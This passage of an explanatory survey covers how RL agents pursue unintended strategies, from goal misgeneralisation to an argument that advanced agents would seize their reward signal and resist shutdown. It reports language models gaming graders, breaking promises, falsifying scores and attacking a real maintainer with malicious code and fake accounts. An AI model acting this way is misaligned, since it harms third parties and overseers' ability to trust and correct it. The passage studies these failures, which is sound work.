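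Their algorithm, NEUBAY, has no penalty. It uses 100 model networks and stops a rollout when their disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the recordings. Rollouts of 64 to 512 steps were common. When the researchers lowered this threshold to a level that a tenth of the recorded moves exceed, the rollouts became shorter and the average score on 12 D4RL datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5. The agents had greatly overestimated their returns, which supports the diagnosis by Sims and colleagues.

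Caution is still useful. NEUBAY set new records on 7 of 33 datasets, but the best penalised method had a higher average in every group of tasks, including 83.6 against 80.1 on those 12 datasets and 64.9 against 28.8 on a set of mazes. On one set of Hopper recordings, adding a penalty to NEUBAY itself raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. NEUBAY performed worst where the recordings covered a narrow range of behaviour. Ni and colleagues also followed the field's custom of choosing some settings by testing policies in the true environment, which an engineer with only recordings could not do.

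### Correcting the model by comparing imagined steps

Penalties steer the agent away from the model's errors but do not correct them. The team that trained the G1 robot corrected errors with new real-world recordings, but these can be expensive or dangerous to make. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) propose a cheaper method, asking people which of two imagined events is more realistic. A person who could not steer a robot through a warehouse can still recognise that an event is unrealistic if a box passes through a wall.

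The method borrows its mathematics from the training of chatbots, where people compare two answers and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Here the dynamics model takes the place of the reward model. Write ℓ(σ) for the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an imagined sequence σ. The predicted chance that a judge finds σ more realistic than σ′ is then

P(σ preferred to σ′) = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(σ′) − ℓ(σ)))

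The faulty warehouse model gives a thrown box a 60 per cent chance of going through the wall and a 40 per cent chance of bouncing off. Given one imagined throw of each kind, the model predicts a 40 per cent chance that the judge will choose the bounce. When the judge chooses it, training adjusts the model to make that choice more likely, which also raises the model's predicted chance of a bounce.

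A judge asked which sequence does the job better might choose the throw through the wall because the box arrives sooner, which would reinforce the exploit. The judge must therefore compare how realistic the sequences are and ignore whether they succeed. RENEW also needs fewer labels because it starts most comparisons from states where several copies of the model disagree.

In 10-by-10 mazes, a model trained on 500 recorded moves predicted 87.6 per cent of all transitions correctly. RENEW raised this to 97.2 per cent with 1,600 labels, compared with 93.2 per cent when the same number of labels was spread over randomly chosen states. The advantage was smaller in 20-by-20 mazes, where RENEW reached 94.9 per cent and random selection reached 93.2 per cent.

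All of these labels came from a program, not from people. The program had access to the true dynamics and chose whichever imagined step was closer to what would really have happened. Bhamidipaty and colleagues call this a diluted form of ordinary supervised learning, since a program that knows the right answer could have given it to the model directly. Training a model from scratch this way took around a million labels to match what a model could learn from 1,000 real transitions. The experiments show that the method can learn from perfect judgements, but not whether people's judgements are good enough. People would probably notice a robot gliding across the floor on trembling feet, but they cannot see that a simulated floor has a friction coefficient of 0.5 when the real one has 0.6.

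The study also measured only the model's accuracy, not the behaviour of agents that plan with it. At 97.2 per cent accuracy, about one transition in 36 is still wrong, and a single wall wrongly predicted to be an opening can lead a planner looking for the shortest route to choose an impossible one.

### Avoiding the unknown or seeking it out

An agent that avoids actions whose results it is uncertain about never learns what those results are. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two slot machines. The recordings show that the first pays out half the time and contain nothing about the second. With a large enough uncertainty penalty, the agent plays the first machine forever, even if the second pays out every time. Similarly, if the wall that the warehouse robot has learned to avoid has an open hatch in it, the robot never discovers that throwing a box through the hatch would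 be quick and acceptable.

R-Max, an early exploration algorithm, reverses the rule. Kidambi and colleagues point out that it already divided an environment into known and unknown parts, much as MOReL does, though not out of caution. R-Max assumes that every unknown move leads to the highest possible reward, so the agent tries the move and either gets that reward or collects the data it was missing. After enough attempts, the move counts as known, and the agent plans with what it has observed. A robot following R-Max would throw its box at the wall repeatedly, see it bounce off, and go back to walking with a better model.

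This optimism depends on the agent being able to act and observe the result. Yu and colleagues note that errors in a model often help an agent that is still interacting with its environment, because they lead it to places where it will be corrected, but do harm when no correction can follow. Optimism can also be a problem in a flawed simulator. If the simulated wall lets boxes through, an agent that tries every unknown move will discover this sooner than a cautious one, but the discovery won't help it in the real warehouse.

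Ni and colleagues take an approach between these two. Their agent trains on many possible versions of the second slot machine, some better than the first and some worse, and remembers what has happened so far. When it meets the real machines, it tries the unfamiliar one briefly and then settles on whichever pays more. If the second machine is worse, the agent loses a few plays compared with the cautious one, and if it is better, the agent gains on every play from then on. This trade is worthwhile when a wrong move means a missed payout. If a wrong move can break the robot, even a few trials may do more harm than the agent could ever make up for.

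## What happens when an agent cannot tell what its reward depends on?

An agent can predict exactly what each of its actions will do and still be wrong about which result earns the reward. In training, "box in the bay" and "box behind the wall" had always earned the same reward, so the warehouse robot could not tell which one the reward depended on, and it carried its box past the relocated bay. Precautions against a faulty model would not have helped, because the robot's model was right.

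### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, reported the first experiments designed to produce this failure. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. The game generates new levels automatically, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers moved it to a random place that the agent could reach.

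The trained agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Counting coins would have understated the failure, because an agent running right often hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports an agent that trained on 100,000 levels and got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them when tested. A program that picked at random among three ways of moving right got it in 55.50 per cent. The agent's small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

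More training of the same kind would not have settled what the reward depended on. For two explanations of the training data D, Bayes' rule gives

P(coin | D) / P(end | D) = [P(D | coin) / P(D | end)] × [P(coin) / P(end)]

Both explanations predict the same reward in every training level, so the first fraction on the right is 1 however many levels there are. Only the second fraction remains, which is the learner's inductive bias, or its tendency to favour some explanations before it sees any data. The same limit applies to a neural network, even though it does not calculate these probabilities, because training cannot favour one of two policies that earn the same reward in every episode.

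Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals that are simpler than the intended one or that come up more often. In one of their mazes, agents received rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents went out of their way to collect keys they could not use. Other biases are hard to predict. When an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time.

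The agent's value estimates did not reliably indicate its goal. The CoinRun agents had one network that chose actions and another, the critic, that estimated the value of each state. The critic had learned to value reaching the end wall. It gave high values to states near the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. But the network that chose actions had learned to go right, so when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases, past the place that the critic valued most.

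Varying the position of the coin largely solved the problem. Placing it at random in 2 per cent of the training levels made the agents much more likely to pursue it. An agent that always ran to the end would have lost at most 2 per cent of its reward, which suggests that a small but consistent difference in reward is enough. *Goal Misgeneralization* found that agents also learned to seek coins anywhere when the training coins were spread over the rightmost fifth of each level. In a maze with a piece of cheese as the goal, however, agents kept heading for the upper right corner until the researchers had spread the cheese over quite a large area. As with domain randomisation, somebody first has to think of the feature to vary.

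### When more information makes a driver worse

An agent that learns by imitation can be similarly mistaken about why the demonstrator acted. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine called this causal confusion in their 2019 paper *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. They illustrate it with two networks that learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. One sees only the road, while the other also sees the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second network learns to brake when the light is on, which fits the recordings very well. When it drives, it fails to brake for obstacles because the light stays off until it brakes, so it drives worse than the network that sees only the road.

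The two drivers are an illustration, but de Haan and his co-authors found the same effect in experiments with video games. Imitators played worse when the screen displayed the player's previous action. People often repeat their last action, so copying the display is an easy way to match a recording.

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes this as the distinction between seeing and doing. Suppose the driver brakes in 10 per cent of the recorded moments and the light is on in exactly those moments. The chance of braking given that the light is on, P(brake | light), is 100 per cent. If an engineer rewires the light to stay on, the driver will still brake only 10 per cent of the time, so P(brake | do(light)) is 10 per cent. Recordings of ordinary driving give only the first number, and finding the second requires an intervention or some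 knowledge of how the car works.

A reinforcement learning agent has an advantage over an imitator because it intervenes, but it may never carry out the intervention that would correct its beliefs. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, analyse agents that choose the best action according to their beliefs about causes and revise those beliefs when the results contradict them. Such an agent can reach a steady state, in which its chosen action produces only evidence that fits its beliefs. Their example is a tribe that performs a ritual before every dawn because its members think the sun would not otherwise rise. They have never skipped the ritual, so they have never seen the sun rise without it.

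The CoinRun agent was in much the same position during training, since running right always led to the coin. The comparison is loose, because the tribe has an explicit belief about what causes the sunrise, while the network may have no belief about what causes its reward.

### A visible world with a hidden fact

An environment is partially observed if the agent cannot see everything that matters about the current state, as in poker. Dibya Ghosh, Jad Rahme and colleagues argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) that limited training effectively makes an environment partially observed even when the agent can see the whole state, because several versions of the environment fit the training episodes and the agent cannot tell which one it is in.

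In one example, an agent has to name the object in a picture and may keep guessing until it is right. The agent can learn the correct answers for the training pictures, so the best policy there is to give one answer and never change it. If a new picture seems 60 per cent likely to be a shirt and 40 per cent likely to be a coat, an agent that always gives the most likely answer will keep saying "shirt", which fails in four cases out of ten. An agent that tries "shirt" and then "coat" needs at most two guesses. Being willing to try a second answer earned no extra reward in training, because the first guess was always right.

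The relocated bay gives the warehouse robot a similar choice. Say the bay is now 5 steps from the robot, and the far side of the wall is 20 steps from both the robot and the bay. The robot could ignore the bay and leave the box behind the wall after 20 steps. It could instead try the bay first and, if no reward arrives, carry the box on, getting there after 25. If q is the probability that the bay is what counts, the expected returns are

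straight to the far side: 0.36 (1 − q)

bay first, then the far side: 0.77 q + 0.28 (1 − q)

Trying the bay is better whenever q is above roughly 10 per cent. The robot has to notice whether it has been rewarded and remember what it has tried, like the agent that Ni and colleagues trained on many possible slot machines. The robot cannot learn this way if nobody sends rewards after training.

An agent of this kind investigates what causes its reward. That would have saved the robot at the relocated bay, but it becomes a problem if the agent considers the reward signal itself a possible cause.

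### The signal or what it stands for

Suppose a sensor above the bay signals a computer to send the reward when it detects the box. The designer intends the reward to mean "the box is in the bay", but in every ordinary episode "I am rewarded when the sensor sends its signal" predicts the same rewards. The robot could test the two explanations by holding a picture of a box in front of the sensor while the bay is empty. If the reward arrives, the intended explanation is wrong. If it does not, the sensor sent no signal, which fits both explanations. Such a test can never rule out the signal explanation, because the robot learns about its reward only through the signal.

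Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would therefore try to control its own reward signal. The argument applies to agents that plan far ahead in an environment they have to learn about. It has six premises:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about how its environment works.
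2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no large bias against the hypothesis that the signal is the goal.
4. Some test would separate that hypothesis from the intended one at little cost.
5. With a rich enough choice of actions, the agent can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out, including control of the signal.
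6. It can probably beat less capable opponents, including people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

Such an agent would test the two hypotheses, find that its reward depends on the signal, and take control of it. To keep the rewards coming, it would also have to stop people from switching it off or repairing the sensor. In a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Michael Cohen defends each of the premises and concludes that an agent meeting all of them would kill everyone.

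The best-known objection is to the first premise. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, and that the agent need not come to seek reward. Training made the warehouse robot throw more often without requiring it to represent reward at all. An agent like this would have no reason to form hypotheses about where its reward comes from.

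Cohen accepts that an agent could play superhuman chess just by trying to win. But he imagines an agent that plays one new video game after another, 50 times each. It can only do well by working out what raises the score and then doing that. He argues that after learning this strategy, the agent would consider it in other settings and find that it works there too.

Turner also points out that people do not generally aim at the reward signals in their own brains. Cohen replies that this comparison works only if people get all their goals from reinforcement learning, and he thinks innate drives such as sexual attraction show that they don't. He is probably right that people are a poor guide to how reinforcement learning agents behave. His video-game example is less conclusive, because it shows only that a flexible agent must be able to investigate what produces a score. A person can do that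 because they enjoy winning, without wanting to tamper with the scoreboard. Whether training produces agents that pursue reward for its own sake is an empirical question.

The premise about rational learning fails for agents that avoid the unknown. A MOReL agent's learned model assigns a permanent penalty to any unfamiliar move, so the agent would not experiment with the sensor. Cohen designed a pessimistic agent with a similar property and notes that developers already train agents to stay close to human behaviour for other reasons. He thinks staying close to human behaviour will become much less useful once agents generally outperform people. Even so, he estimates that, of the argument's premises, this one is the most likely to fail for a substantial share of advanced agents.

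An inductive bias could also lead an agent to give the signal hypothesis little weight. For an agent that has only seen chess positions, "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler explanation than one involving a computer and a particular memory cell. Cohen accepts this for chess but not for agents that do economically useful work, because they need a model of the real world that already includes computers. In the CoinRun experiments, such biases determined which goal the agent learned whenever the data fitted two goals. Those agents had no means of interfering with their reward, however, so the results do not show whether an inductive bias would favor the signal hypothesis.

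Whether running the test and acting on its result is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 every 20 steps by delivering boxes. Taking over the sensor would require 50 steps without a delivery, after which the robot would receive a reward of 1 at every step.

| Effective horizon | Value of continuing to deliver | Value of taking over the sensor |
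|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 0.012 | 0.00007 |
| 20 steps | 0.56 | 1.54 |

An agent with the shorter horizon would keep delivering boxes. A short horizon made throwing the box more attractive because the throw brought reward quickly, but it protects against schemes that take a long time to produce reward. Cohen agrees that short-sighted agents are an exception, and so are agents that stop learning, which gain nothing from a test. He expects many developers to want agents that plan far ahead and keep learning, and he doubts that anyone could ensure that every possible test would lose the agent a lot of reward.

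Cohen also gives the best counterexample to the premise that control is achievable, a design in which the agent and a human operator stay in a sealed room for a whole episode. The agent considers only rewards from that episode, and opening the room ends it, so the agent gains nothing from influencing the outside world. Few developers would accept this arrangement unless they already believed the argument.

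The last premise, that the agent would win, seems doubtful for any system that people can still switch off. Cohen does not apply it to human-level agents or say when more capable ones will arrive. The argument therefore depends on agents reaching a level of ability that he describes as enough to take over the world.

He estimates at least a 39 per cent chance of catastrophe by adding up his probabilities for each route to survival and subtracting the sum from 100. These probabilities are personal judgements, and several concern laws that governments might pass, so the estimate is a poor measure of how strong the six premises are. The argument is more useful for showing which features of an agent matter. It would not apply to an agent that starts with a complete and correct model of its environment, including what counts as success. AlphaZero had such a model for its board games, but nobody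 can write one for the real world.

### What language models do when they know what the grader wants

Researchers can now test part of this argument on language models. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, where an automated grader scores each answer. A model that aims to satisfy its grader behaves like one that aims to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader's scores match those intentions.

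*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model follows its grader's preferences or its users' by making the two conflict. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, took four successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and trained copies of each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy might learn that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones, while another learned the reverse. The documents described only these preferences and never showed a model acting on them. If the two copies then used different quotation marks, the difference showed whose preference the model followed.

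The researchers used documents because a model that reads the grader's preference in its instructions may recognise a test. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European law. Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 followed the grader's preference more than earlier ones did. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict did not involve the grader. The trend was clear on short programming problems but mixed on some other tests.

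A further experiment involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
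|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often after learning that the grader rewards finishing as it had before reading any documents. Its behavior changed only when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. A test of its willingness to falsify reports gave similar results.

These results weaken Turner's objection as a general claim about trained models. Højmark and colleagues cite his point that a model can earn high rewards without representing reward, and they count a model as reward-seeking only if its beliefs about the grader affect what it does. The late version of o3 met this standard, but the standard covers both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks it for some other purpose. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family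 of motivations that training could favour about equally, and these experiments were not designed to distinguish between them.

The experiments also leave most of the other premises untested. The documents told o3 what the grader would reward, so it did not have to choose whether to find out. Writing code in the style the grader rewards, or breaking a promise in order to pass its tests, is also much less extreme than seizing control of the grader. Language-model agents that tamper with their tests come closer to seizing control.

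In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. This was one person's project on a different model, so it does not refute the result for o3, but it suggests that reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic graders is not enough by itself to produce the effect.

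Teun van der Weij and colleagues try to explain such differences in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their mathematical framework separates the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, and they tested it on several training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

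Training in many environments might favor reward-seeking, a general strategy of working out what the grader wants, over habits that work in only one environment. Suppose training includes 10,000 successful episodes. If they all come from one environment, they can all reinforce a habit that works only there. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, only about 100 can reinforce each local habit, but all 10,000 can still reinforce reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* finds a similar result in a toy model, where enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate even when it is very rare at the start.

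The prediction concerns whether training would produce the kind of agent that Cohen and his co-authors describe, not whether such an agent could gain control of its reward. It also complicates the remedy that worked in CoinRun. Moving the coin helped because an agent that ran to the end of the level then earned less than one that looked for the coin. An agent that works out what the grader wants loses no reward when the coin moves, and the extra variety may even favour it.

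## Does an agent that knows more behave as intended?

More knowledge should remove strategies that depend on the agent's own mistakes, such as the warehouse robot's throws at a solid wall. But it should also make it easier for the agent to find strategies that depend on the designer's omissions, such as throws through a wall with faulty collision checks.

The experiments with world models mostly fit the first prediction. The imagined box stopped jumping into the G1 robot's hand after its developers corrected the model. The cautious offline methods that collapsed under the true dynamics are only a partial exception, because their remaining mistakes were about the value of states they had never acted in.

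The second prediction implies that improving an agent's skill can lower the intended return. Suppose the robot in the flawed simulator lands 40 per cent of its throws in the bay and earns nothing for a miss. Throwing is then worth 0.4 × 0.77, or 0.31, so the robot prefers the walk, which is worth 0.36. If its aim improves to 50 per cent, throwing is worth 0.39 and the robot switches. The stated return rises from 0.36 to 0.39, but if the designer counts a thrown box as a failure, the intended return falls from 0.36 to zero. The designer could not have predicted this fall from the earlier returns.

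### Larger networks, longer journeys

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, looked for this pattern in four simulations: highway traffic, an official setting social-distancing rules during an epidemic, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards, trained agents on them, and scored the agents by the reward they had intended. Their main measure of capability was the size of the agent's neural networks, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

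| Simulation | Flaw in the stated reward | Did larger networks earn less intended reward? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed, not short journeys | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalises harm to health too little | No | No |
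| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Insulin | Counts health risk, not cost | Yes | No |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |

The clearest case involves cars joining a highway from a ramp. Small networks let their car merge, which slowed the traffic a little, while larger ones stopped the car on the ramp. Suppose there are 19 cars on the highway and one on the ramp, and that merging makes all 20 travel at 18 metres per second. If the ramp car stays put, the other 19 can travel at 20, and the average speed rises to 19. But the average time to travel a kilometre also rises, from 56 seconds to about 78, if the run lasts ten minutes and the stuck car is counted as taking all of it. The larger network had correctly learned that merging slows other drivers, but the designers had overlooked how little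 one stationary car lowers an average speed.

Pan and colleagues also varied capability in three other ways. In Riverraid, longer training first raised the intended reward and then lowered it, although larger networks had done no harm with the same flaw. Finer control over a car's acceleration lowered the intended reward and hardly changed the stated one. In the epidemic simulation, they gave the agent better information by testing more of the population for infection. This comes closest to a test of knowledge alone, and it had the weakest effect. The intended reward fell slightly, with no clear change in the stated one.

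Some of the failures also depend on how the researchers defined the intended reward. In the epidemic task, the larger network imposed restrictions early and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. It did worse only because the intended reward included a penalty for the political backlash from restricting people before they could see a reason. The larger insulin network lowered the patient's risk but used more insulin, which is a failure if the patient's main need is to save money. The traffic result is more convincing because hardly anyone would want a car to wait on the ramp forever.

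Four of the nine flawed rewards did no harm as networks grew. With the shooting penalty in Riverraid, larger networks flew more skilfully, survived longer and scored more points in the ordinary game. But some agents found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of a level, where it can survive indefinitely without shooting.

### Agents that know how computers work

A language-model agent starts with far more knowledge than the agents in those simulations. Its environment may be an operating system, a test suite or a website, and it has read a great deal about all of these before training on any task. The dynamics of such an environment are what happens when the agent runs a command. Dharna and colleagues argue that building on such models has not eliminated the older failures and can "supercharge" them. FunSearch, which altered the correct answer in a computer's memory, was built on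 a language model.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that had both an honest solution and a shortcut. In one task, the agent had to pick out certain records from a large log, which takes about eight steps when done honestly. OpenAI's o3 listed the folder's contents, found a file of answers meant for the grader, and copied them, all in two steps. In another task, the agent had to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking program, found that it never opened the trained model, and submitted invented scores with an empty file. Both agents understood their environment correctly, but the people who set up the tasks had left the answers where the agent could read them and had not made the checker test the trained model.

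The share of runs with an exploit ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3 exploited the tasks in only 0.6 per cent of runs, although it shares R1-Zero's architecture and initial training on text and so started with much the same knowledge of the world. Greater knowledge of computers is therefore a poor explanation for the gap between the two models. Their later training consisted of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero and mainly of imitating good answers for V3. Reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap, because other details of that training also differed.

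Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, found the same trend in four pairs of open models, each pair consisting of a model before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The training raised the rate of exploits by between 32 and 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent on programming tasks and 43 per cent on tasks such as customer service and sales. Part of the increase came from greater competence, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough into the harder tasks to cheat. Giving a model more time to reason had a weaker effect. All six models tested used exploits more often at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error.

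An agent can appear safe because it is incompetent. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) turned the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles about safe behaviour, into text. In a puzzle that tests whether an agent accepts interruption, language models scored well on the hidden measure of safety because they had misunderstood the environment. A more capable model that understood the puzzle could have scored worse.

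A test from November 2026 shows how general knowledge can lead a model to search for an exploit that its environment does not contain. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine current models 20 difficult repairs to large open-source programs, after removing the finished solutions and cutting off the network. Nearly every model still searched for a finished solution, first in the project's stored history and then elsewhere on the computer, mostly on the hardest tasks. In one run, a DeepSeek model reasoned that developers often build such tests by rewinding a copy of a project, so the copy might still contain the repair. Agents had found repairs this way in SWE-bench, a widely used public set of such tasks. The DeepSeek model found nothing and went back to the task.

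The second prediction explains why the models searched, and the first explains why they stopped. Gui thinks the models learned to search in training environments that leaked their answers. He had no access to their training, so this is a guess, though a reasonable one. It fits an older experiment summarised in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), in which models trained on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks sometimes went on to rewrite their own reward functions, though in fewer than 1 per cent of attempts. According to the review, such a series might not arise in ordinary training.

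Gui's totals probably include some honest work, because he counts looking through installed libraries as an attempt to find the answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception to the pattern. In its only recorded case, it looked at installed packages while repairing a build system, which Gui accepts as ordinary engineering.

### A real person in the test environment

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well models can hack. In each challenge, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 19 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, by AISI's count (quoted in Willison, 2026). Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of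 its 43 runs. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no harm.

Both AISI and Mythos 5 lacked relevant knowledge. Cyber Daily reports that a configuration error had left the challenges without an apparent solution, and that AISI had not thought it necessary to forbid models with alignment training from using social engineering (manipulating people). Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. If this false belief caused the attack, knowing that the maintainer was real should have stopped it.

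Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They summarized the run up to the moment before the attack so that the model could continue from the summary. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they let Mythos 5 continue while another program simulated the results of its actions, so that nothing reached the internet.

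With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack, or preparations for it, in every one of 25 runs. Yet when the researchers stopped and asked it about the situation, it needed only about four additions to answer, more often than not, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, the model continued in only 3 of 25 runs, a far larger change in behaviour than the facts had produced.

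Unintended strategies can be sorted by whether the agent would continue if it knew its true environment, and this experiment tests that almost directly. Mythos 5 did continue, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the attack. The test is imperfect because a model may not rely on a fact placed in its notes. Mythos 5 often reasoned its way back to the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, all favouring that conclusion. One was that the maintainer used AI coding tools, which many real programmers also use. The model also reached that conclusion more often the longer it worked on the task.

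They call this a form of motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task. They had no access to the training data, so the cause remains uncertain. If they are right, the model formed the false belief partly because it was pursuing the goal, and it would respond to further facts by finding new arguments against them.

In other incidents, people had given the agent a false belief. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Claude's instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Accurate instructions might have prevented some of that behaviour, although Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic found the same bias in Mythos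 5's reasoning there.

### Newer models that attack less

To find out whether the July incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 simulated hacking challenges in which a model could attack an uninvolved third party. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code, and which reason its written reasoning mainly gave when it held back:

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
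|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

OpenAI's three models attacked more often as they became more capable. GPT-5.5's perfect record is due in large part to obstacles it could not get past, like the clumsy robot that walks because its throws miss. The attack rate of Anthropic's models rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and then fell almost to zero in later models, which suggests that greater ability does not necessarily lead to more exploits.

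The later Claude models were also much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If awareness explains it, the newer models have only become better at recognising which environment they are in, and may behave differently in one they take to be real. The result for GPT-6 Astra is also uncertain, because in 89 per cent of its runs it stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated. It might act differently if it believed they were real.

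Good behaviour in one environment is weak evidence of good behaviour in another. Opus 4.8 did not search for leaked answers in Gui's coding tasks. But in AISI's reconstruction of the July incident, the same model frequently continued the attack, even though it said when asked that the attack would harm a real person.

### Knowing what people want

Forgetting to forbid something may be harmless if the agent can work out what the designer would have said. Language models are much better able to do this than a robot that learned only from rewards. On this view, an agent that knows more should fill in the gaps in its instructions instead of exploiting them.

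Results from Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, seem to support this. They asked agents to build 30 pieces of software, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The written specification required the features to work together, but the agents could see only tests of each feature alone, not a second set that combined them. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests but scored lower on the hidden ones. Stronger models had a smaller gap, though none closed it. The gap also widened with the size of the task. Among the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code.

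Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad. One agent plainly exploited the visible tests by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that only looked up their answers. But a weak model also produces a gap if it builds each feature as intended and fails to make them work together. Some of the improvement in stronger models therefore comes from making fewer mistakes, as the first prediction leads one to expect, and is not evidence that they are less prone to exploit tests.

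Spelling out what people want helps. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the particular exploit available in a task, every model used it less often, except one whose rate was already low. In the sales task, the rate fell almost to zero. In another task, models invented a summary of an article whose file was missing. Telling them to skip anything they could not solve cut this to below 3 per cent for every model but one. But these instructions named the exploit or offered an alternative to it, so the designer had to know about the problem in advance. They also worked less well on programming tasks.

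An agent can know what people want and still not act on it. Mythos 5 could state that an attack was out of scope and still carry it out, and the late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied broke its promises when it believed its grader rewarded finishing the task. So far, the evidence favors the prediction that capable agents will find more of their designers' omissions over the hope that knowledge will make them behave as intended. Knowledge and skill determine which exploits an agent can find, but the two DeepSeek models show that training strongly influences whether it uses them.

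That influence can work in the designer's favour, and the low exploit rates of several Claude models suggest that it sometimes does. But Thaman found that models that almost never exploited the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions, where the honest solution took more work. Removing the opportunities for exploits was more dependable. Simple changes to the environment, such as keeping the grader's files out of the agent's reach, cut exploits by 88 per cent without reducing the share of tasks the models solved.

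## How are unintended strategies detected?

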